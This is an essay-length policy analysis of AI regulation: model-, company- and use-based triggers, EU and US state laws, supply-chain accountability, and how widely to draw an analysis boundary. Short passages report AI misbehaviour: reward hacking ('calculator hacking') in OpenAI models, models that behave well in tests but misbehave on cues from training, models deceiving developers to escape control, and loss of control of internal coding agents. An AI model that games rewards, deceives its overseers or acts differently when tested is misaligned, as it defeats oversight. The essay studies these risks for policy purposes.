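Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to regulating models directly for dangerous properties, such as deceiving their developers. They argue that experts still disagree about how to recognize such properties, and that a developer would have a reason not to look for them if finding one brought it under the law.

Their last argument is that some risks come from a company's conduct. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly abolish the committee responsible for preventing both. It might also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a capable agent that knows little about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows a lot about them.

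One argument for regulating companies is that AI developers resemble banks. Drug regulators mostly approve one product at a time, because a pill seldom becomes riskier through anything its maker does after it leaves the factory. A bank's lapse can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators watch the bank. The comparison with banks fits a model that runs on its developer's machines, but a model that people have downloaded is more like the pill.

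I think the argument from conduct is the hardest to answer, and recent accidents support it. Uber's lack of a safety division and Anthropic's unsealed test environment were not features of any model. The arguments about measurement are less decisive, because spending is also a proxy and is hard to define. A large technology company, for example, would have to decide which salaries count as research on general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more convincingly that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models, so legislators would have to revise a trigger based on companies less often.

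A company-based law also avoids having to define a "new" model. Under a model-based law, someone must decide whether a small change to the weights or the scaffolding requires a new disclosure. A covered company could instead report regularly on any important new abilities or tendencies it has found in anything it is training or running.

### The case for regulating the use

The same model can recommend a film or advise a man with chest pain to rest at home. Rules based on use impose heavier duties for medical advice, and can assign them to people who know the circumstances. A hospital knows who its patients are and who reads the alerts at night, whereas the developer usually doesn't.

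Ball and Ramakrishnan object that use-based rules can be broader and more burdensome than rules for developers. HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI decisions that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. The bill's definition of a decision included small steps toward a larger one. For example, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

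That example is a better reason to define "decision" more narrowly than to give up on use-based rules, since a rule for software that advises people with emergency symptoms would cover far fewer users. Better drafting won't resolve another of their objections. If a model acquires a tendency to deceive during training, its customers can't be expected to find it, and may be the ones it deceives. A rule that applies when a customer starts using a model also would not have covered Anthropic's 2026 incidents, which happened during the company's own tests.

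### What the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, and separately regulates general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model which generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption implies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

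According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's law originally combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with one of $100 million in computing costs, much like the final version of SB 1047. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the state then adopted California's revenue test for large developers. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

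| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, and use in certain regulated products | Risk management, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 for listed uses |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | General ability, with 10²³ operations as a guide; more duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ | Documentation and copyright policy; for systemic risk, also testing, security and incident reports | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
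| California SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two tests | Published framework, reports within 72 hours, disclosure of owners | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two tests | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |

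The European date for listed uses was originally August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new timetable. The Illinois dates are from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three state laws target both models and companies. They cover a developer based on the compute used to train its model, and the developer's obligations depend on its revenue. Many of the duties concern how the company runs its business. Ball and Ramakrishnan considered this combination a sensible intermediate step.

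California's law only partly solves the problem of regulating small but very capable reasoning models. It requires a large developer to have a safety framework for its "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). The developer owes no safety report on a smaller model, however capable it is. The whistleblower rules are broader and protect employees who report catastrophic risks from any of the developer's general-purpose models, whatever their size.

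California's law also defines a reportable incident narrowly. The incident must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The law probably didn't require a report of Anthropic's 2026 incidents, since they hurt nobody and the company attributed the worst one to recklessness. This seems a serious gap, because engineers in other industries learn a great deal from near misses like these.

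Illinois has gone furthest in checking what companies do. It is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result, and it gets access to unredacted documents. But the audit checks whether the developer complies with the law, which includes following its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass.

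Congress hadn't passed a comparable law by 4 December 2026. The news site Transformer compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would target models by requiring approval before an advanced model is released, while the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

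### Three hard cases for company triggers

Suppose a company of 30 people uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model on genetic sequences, and the model turns out to be good at designing dangerous viruses. A $1 billion spending trigger would not cover it. Nor would the state laws, both because it used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and because they cover only models trained on broad data for a wide range of tasks. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, would have covered it, because the order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

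California's legislators acknowledged in the law itself that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer either. If such models spread widely, they would favor spending heavily to protect infrastructure, and they worry that restricting who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules. That is reasonable, but it means that the law can't decide which rules apply solely by looking at the company.

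The second case, a company that moves its AI work into a subsidiary to stay under the limit, is easier to deal with. Courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating firms under common control as one, and so few companies are at the frontier that a sham would be obvious. The state laws add up the revenue of all affiliates, so a subsidiary with no sales that trains models for a parent with $2 billion in sales still counts as large.

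The revenue test can miss a start-up that raises $5 billion from investors who don't control it and spends $2 billion a year on training, but has nothing to sell yet. With no revenue, it isn't a "large" developer under any of the three laws, although Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover it. If it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model on release. But the civil penalties for breaking those rules in California and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) apply only to large developers. A legislator could fix this by covering companies with either high revenue or high spending.

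Openly released weights are the hardest of the three cases. A law can require the company to assess the model before release, but thousands of people may then run and alter it, and few of them will meet any company-based trigger. Under the European guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one that doesn't, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

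This spares small firms that adapt a model for their customers. But removing a model's safeguards usually takes a tiny fraction of its training compute, so the person who does it would normally stay far below the threshold. A use-based rule could punish whoever then commits a crime with the model, but to prevent the harm, the law has to act before release or strengthen the defences of likely victims.

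### How responsibility thins out along the chain

Most AI products pass through several companies, and each can plausibly blame another when something goes wrong. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for how far along the supply chain a company can see. The hospital with the symptom-checking chatbot knows its vendor, but it may not know which developer the vendor rents its model from, and it almost certainly doesn't know who labelled the training data.

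Engineers' habits make this worse. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated accountabilities in the “AI supply chain”* (2023). The engineers often thought that the questions in ethical guidelines were outside their power or their job, and belonged to someone earlier or later in the supply chain. This is partly because good engineering practice is to build software in modules, so that the person who writes one needs to know very little about the rest. The interviews are evidence of how engineers think about responsibility, but they don't show how much harm results.

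An invented example shows why dividing responsibility can leave everyone doing too little. Suppose a $100,000 change to the chatbot would prevent $250,000 of expected harm to patients. Four companies in the chain would each pay a quarter of any damages, so each would save

$250,000 ÷ 4 = $62,500

by making the change. No company will spend $100,000 to save $62,500, although the change is clearly worth making.

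Contracts could solve this. If each company contributed $25,000, the vendor could make the change and all four would come out ahead. But a developer with thousands of customers offers standard terms, which a hospital has little power to renegotiate. The patients, who have the most at stake, aren't party to the contract.

The law can also require companies to share information that helps them spot dangers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. The vendor can then check whether the developer intended the model for medical advice. Developers of openly released models are exempt if the model poses no systemic risk, partly because so much about it is already public. Information also has to flow back from the hospital, which will be the first to notice that patients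 with heart attacks are getting bad advice. But even a vendor with perfect information would, by the sums above, save only $62,500 by removing the danger.

Liability does change companies' incentives. A vendor that had to pay for all of the harm would spend $100,000 to save $250,000. The law could also let an injured patient recover the full amount from any of the four companies and leave them to divide the bill. That protects the patient if one company is bankrupt, but the patient's lawyer will probably sue the richest company, which may not be the one that could have prevented the harm. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This makes sense when the fault is in the model's weights, which no customer can fix, but less sense when the hospital left urgent alerts unread.

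### Acting at one point on a wide problem

Sexual images of real people, made or shared without their consent, are a good example of a wide problem with narrow remedies. Data sets may contain such images, models may generate new ones, websites host them, search engines lead people to them, and payment companies handle the money. A regulator who studied only the model would overlook most of this. Yet each remedy acts on one part:

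- Developers of data sets can remove the images before anyone trains a model on them.
- Model developers can test whether their models produce such images and block them.
- Payment companies can refuse to serve sites that sell them.
- Websites in the United States must remove them when a victim gives notice, under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

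A regulator can choose among such remedies by starting from the harm, mapping everything that contributes to it, and asking who is best placed to act. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal listed four things that a good regulator or standard-setter needs: independence, expertise, operational capacity, and the ability to represent the people affected. One organization seldom has all four. The builder of a data set has the operational capacity to filter it, and cleaning it once helps every model later trained on it. But charities that work with victims are better at identifying the images, and victims have more reason to trust them. The charities can therefore keep a database of known images for the builders to check against.

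Although the data set is much narrower than the problem, it may be the best place to begin. The same reasoning can justify a compute threshold or an export rule for chips, even if neither a model nor a chip accounts for much of the harm by itself. An official can use a threshold to decide which companies to inspect first without believing that 10²⁶ operations make a model dangerous.

People may misleadingly measure success at the same narrow point. If the leading developers blocked a million requests for such images and the people making those requests switched to downloaded models, the developers' figures would look excellent while the number of victims stayed the same. Regulators therefore need to count victims as well as blocked requests, and no single company in the chain can do that for them.

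## How wide to draw the boundary

Counting victims as well as blocked requests means looking beyond any one company, but every extra supplier or regulator in an analysis takes time and adds guesswork. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) holds that people can design safety into and across whole systems but never solely into a model, which comes close to saying that an analyst should always include as much as possible. That view may be right about how to make AI safe, but it may still be poor advice about how much to study.

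### No natural place to stop

Every system is part of a larger one. The hospital with the chatbot belongs to a health service, which depends on taxes, an electricity grid and nurses who trained abroad. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the American social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) called the choice of where to stop dividing a system "somewhat arbitrary". The choice of how much of a system's surroundings to include is somewhat arbitrary too.

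The boundary of a narrow unit can also be unclear. A developer may sell a model together with a filter that blocks dangerous answers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classes the filter as part of the system rather than the model, even if the developer markets the bundle as a model.

In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and Thomas advise engineers to draw the system boundary around the parts that designers have some control over. At a nuclear plant, the release of radioactive material falls inside the boundary and the wind falls outside. This is a good rule for deciding what to fix, but anyone estimating how many people a release would harm also needs to know about the wind.

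In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI company might lose control of the coding agents it uses internally, and drew the boundary around the company. They accepted that society would bear the worst losses, but thought that analysing the company and society together would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), most risk modellers would draw the boundary more narrowly, around the AI system. Both choices suit their purposes, but a buyer has less help in choosing a boundary, because existing standards offer little guidance on systems built from several vendors' parts and no standard way to list dependencies (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*).

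Brackett (2026) warns in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that governments can lose track of their priorities if they define the AI supply chain too broadly, and miss risks if they define it too narrowly. For example, American policy has concentrated on the fastest AI chips and largely overlooked field-programmable gate arrays, chips that buyers can reconfigure after manufacture. Defence systems rely on these chips, which are made on older kinds of production line, where China has built a great deal of capacity. Brackett recommends that the US government specify which components each of its AI initiatives covers. That is sensible, but keeping such a list short is evidently hard, since the brief's own recommendations range from chip packaging to programming languages.

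### Wide claims are hard to test

Two laboratories that give the same model the same questions should get similar scores, but a claim that a company's habits will lead to disaster is much harder to test. Carlucci and colleagues note that no catastrophic loss of control has yet happened, so there is no past rate to work from. They also expect other analysts using their methods and sources to draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

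But ease of measurement is a poor guide to importance. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments that wait for firm evidence will neglect some problems simply because they are hard to study. Existing tests also have large gaps. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 benchmarks and found that none scored whether a model's answer helps the user check it, which could matter a great deal in an office where staff review the answers.

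A wide analysis can also produce narrow claims that are easy to check. Carlucci and colleagues searched developers' published safety frameworks and the relevant laws. They found a named role with authority to expand a model's use inside the company, but none with authority to cut it back. Any developer could answer this by naming who has that authority. Most claims about organizations are harder to check. Kroll and colleagues favour the wide view, but they still list better empirical grounding for AI safety processes as a task for future research.

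### Wide evidence arrives late

The Swedish screening trial reported its final results almost five years after the first mammogram, whereas a benchmark may take an afternoon. Adding a single piece of context to a quick test can reduce the delay. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They used the share of bad replies as a forecast, which they could compare with the real rate after release.

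When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On the categories where the two could be compared, the new method was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%. The new method predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts for only 11 of 20 categories beat a simple guess that the rate would not change. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

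To find the cause of such errors, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on real conversations that GPT-5.4 had already had, which ruled out changes in what people asked. The largest errors mostly remained, and they came from differences between the simulated and real environments, probably including the tools. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. OpenAI therefore knows that improving the copy would help more than collecting newer conversations. The method still covers only one reply at a time and can't show whether anybody acted on that reply.

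### Capable models may act alike everywhere

If a model behaved the same way in every setting, there would be less reason to study settings. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models three tasks: steering a drone in wind, sorting emergency patients and investing money. The models rated the danger and then chose how cautiously to act. Five of them ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, on all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious on the other two. Excluding Grok 4 after seeing the results overstates the agreement, but the other five were still strikingly consistent.

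*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) covers 318 features of agents' behaviour. Of these, 79 (about a quarter) were repeatable on the same task, held across types of task and differed between models. That is enough to show that models have stable traits, but there is still a lot of behaviour that a buyer couldn't predict from the model's name.

Models' values seem to depend more on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of outcomes, either while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treated ten of one outcome as equal to one of another while writing a news article might require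 about 25 while writing a video script.

In the study's part on preferences between countries, the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings, and the smallest, Llama 8B, changed significantly in 15. This is the opposite of what the argument from capability predicts, though five models are too few to establish a trend. Some of the change may just be competent writing, since a video script should sound different from a news article.

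Consistent behaviour in tested settings is also weak evidence about behaviour in untested ones. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave much more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that after common remedies for this, models can behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave again when a prompt contains cues from the original training.

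Even perfectly consistent behaviour wouldn't make outcomes consistent, because hospitals with the same chatbot can still handle its alerts differently.

### When parts can stand alone

Simon offered a better reason for studying small units. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the links within its parts are much stronger than the links between them. Each part then behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and depends on them only in aggregate over a long one.

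His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Within hours, the cubicles in each room reach about the same temperature. The rooms take days to even out with each other, and in the meantime one thermometer per room is enough.

Waiting times can work the same way. Suppose hospitals A and B each have an emergency department and a walk-in clinic, and patients tend to move to shorter queues. Each number in this invented matrix is the strength of the link between two queues.

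| | A, emergency | A, walk-in | B, emergency | B, walk-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, emergency** | – | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A, walk-in** | 0.40 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B, emergency** | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 0.40 |
| **B, walk-in** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | – |

Each day, the waiting time wᵢ in queue i changes by

Σ rᵢⱼ(wⱼ − wᵢ)

where the sum runs over the other queues j, and rᵢⱼ is the number in the matrix. Say the waits start at 8 and 4 hours in hospital A and at 3 and 1 in hospital B. After two days, the gap between A's two queues has shrunk from four hours to eight minutes, while the gap between the hospitals' averages is still 3.7 hours. A manager at A who ignored B completely would misjudge A's average wait by only nine minutes. After 60 days the same manager would be wrong by nearly two hours, but could have avoided this by keeping track of B's average alone.

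A shortage of the insulating film used in AI chips wouldn't stop chips that are already running, so a hospital manager can leave the film out of this year's plan. A five-year plan might represent the film, the factories and the power stations with one number, the price of the AI service.

AI breaks the pattern in at least three ways. First, one part can have strong links to almost everything else. Simon made an exception for consumers, whose spending affects most industries at once, and a widely used model may be in a similar position. If both hospitals use the same chatbot and an update makes it send more people in, all four queues grow on the same day.

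Many weak links can also add up, and *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025) stresses that analysts must still count them in aggregate at higher levels. If there were 40 other hospitals like B, each of A's queues would have 80 outside links of 0.01, for a total of 0.8. That is twice the strength of the link inside the hospital.

Finally, a weak link can suddenly become a strong one. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, called the hope of near-decomposability "a little optimistic" because the effects of links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and hard to predict. *Simon on complexity* (2013) also treats nonlinearity as a problem for the idea. The link between the US Commerce Department and Claude Fable 5's customers became strong in June, when the department issued an order against the model. No matrix based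 on the previous year's data would have had a large number for that link.

### Who a boundary leaves out

Simon's condition helps an analyst decide what to omit from a forecast, but not which outcomes are worth forecasting. The Swiss social scientist Werner Ulrich developed a method called boundary critique to help with the second decision. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) argue that every analysis selects some facts and leaves out others, and that this selection serves some people better than others once people act on it.

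The method has 12 questions in four groups. Users answer each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. The answers in the table are invented.

| Group | A typical question | How things are at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | Managers who want fewer telephone calls |
| Control | Who decides? | The purchasing department |
| Knowledge | Whose expertise counts? | The vendor's engineers, but not the night nurses |
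| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who bear the consequences but have no part in the decision? | Nobody speaks for patients who can't use a website |

Ulrich and Reynolds think that analysts can't avoid leaving some things out and that people should be open about what they select, whereas the earlier systems thinker C. West Churchman wanted to include ever more of the world.

Ulrich (2022) adds that choosing which boundary to act on is a matter of legitimacy rather than validity. This seems half right, because whether the hospital owes anything to patients without internet access is a question of values, but once it has decided to count them, whether the chatbot's test score predicts how they fare is a question of fact. In the sufficiency test, people have to argue about which outcome Y to care about, then gather evidence on whether the unit U is enough to predict it.

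### A procedure for choosing

These ideas suggest a procedure with four steps:

1. Name the decision and the available options.
2. Measure the narrowest unit that can distinguish between the options.
3. List the facts outside that unit that could reverse the decision.
4. Widen the analysis only for the facts worth finding out.

A fact is worth finding out if

p × G > K

where p is the chance that it would reverse the decision, G is what would be gained by switching in that case, and K is the cost of finding out, including any delay. This assumes that the inquiry gives a clear answer, and a less reliable inquiry is worth less. If a fact couldn't change the choice, p is zero, however interesting the fact may be.

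### A housing office buys an AI service

Suppose that a city's housing office wants an AI service to check 40,000 applications a year for emergency rent support. Vendors A and B offer three-year contracts at the same price. (All figures are invented.) A published score for each vendor's model would be the easiest evidence to get, but the office would also be buying the vendor's software and instructions. It therefore tests both complete systems on 1,000 past applications. A gets 6% wrong and B gets 9% wrong, so the office leans towards A.

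The first outside fact on its list is how well caseworkers catch the mistakes. B displays the passage in the application that supports each conclusion, which might make checking easier. If caseworkers caught 20% of A's mistakes and 60% of B's, the numbers left each year would be

A: 40,000 × 0.06 × 0.8 = 1,920

B: 40,000 × 0.09 × 0.4 = 1,440

At $500 for each remaining mistake, B would then save $720,000 over the contract. The office thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a difference like this, and otherwise expects caseworkers to catch the same share of mistakes with either service. Finding out is worth up to $180,000 (0.25 × $720,000), and a six-week trial with caseworkers would cost $60,000, so the office should widen its analysis to include them.

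The list also includes the supply of chips. Both vendors rent the same kind of chips from the same cloud company, so a shortage might raise prices, but it would affect them about equally and wouldn't make B a better choice than A. The office therefore doesn't need to study chip factories or mines. A government deciding whether to build its own data centre would need to look further into the chip supply, because a shortage might leave the building empty.

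Some questions about suppliers are easy enough to ask anyway. The office can ask each vendor whether it has tested a second model in case it loses access to the first. It can also ask where the model comes from, which Brackett thinks federal purchasing guidance should address for sensitive government uses.

Boundary critique shows that the office's own test leaves out people who gave up on the form, because all 1,000 past applications came from people who managed to apply. A tenants' advice charity could help some of those left out write applications for a second test. The charity might also challenge the $500 figure, which may cover the office's costs but is far less than a family loses when a mistake leaves it without a home.

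The office should also record what it left out. According to the University of York's *1.1.1 Defining system scope*, guidance for robots and autonomous systems, assurance doesn't cover anything outside the defined system, and responsibility for it lies elsewhere. It is worth recording exactly who is responsible, since in a chain of suppliers it can easily be nobody.

The weakest step is making the list, because nobody can list a fact that hasn't occurred to them, and the values of p are guesses. Asking caseworkers and tenants to add to the list would help, as would incident reports from other cities. A contract that the office can leave after a year would let it act on evidence that arrives late. For irreversible harms, the office should widen its analysis even when p is small, because G is so large.

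Two facts may also matter only in combination. The lack of a tested second model might not change the office's choice by itself, and a plan to close the paper application route might not either. But if both are true and the vendor loses its model, tenants will have no way to apply.
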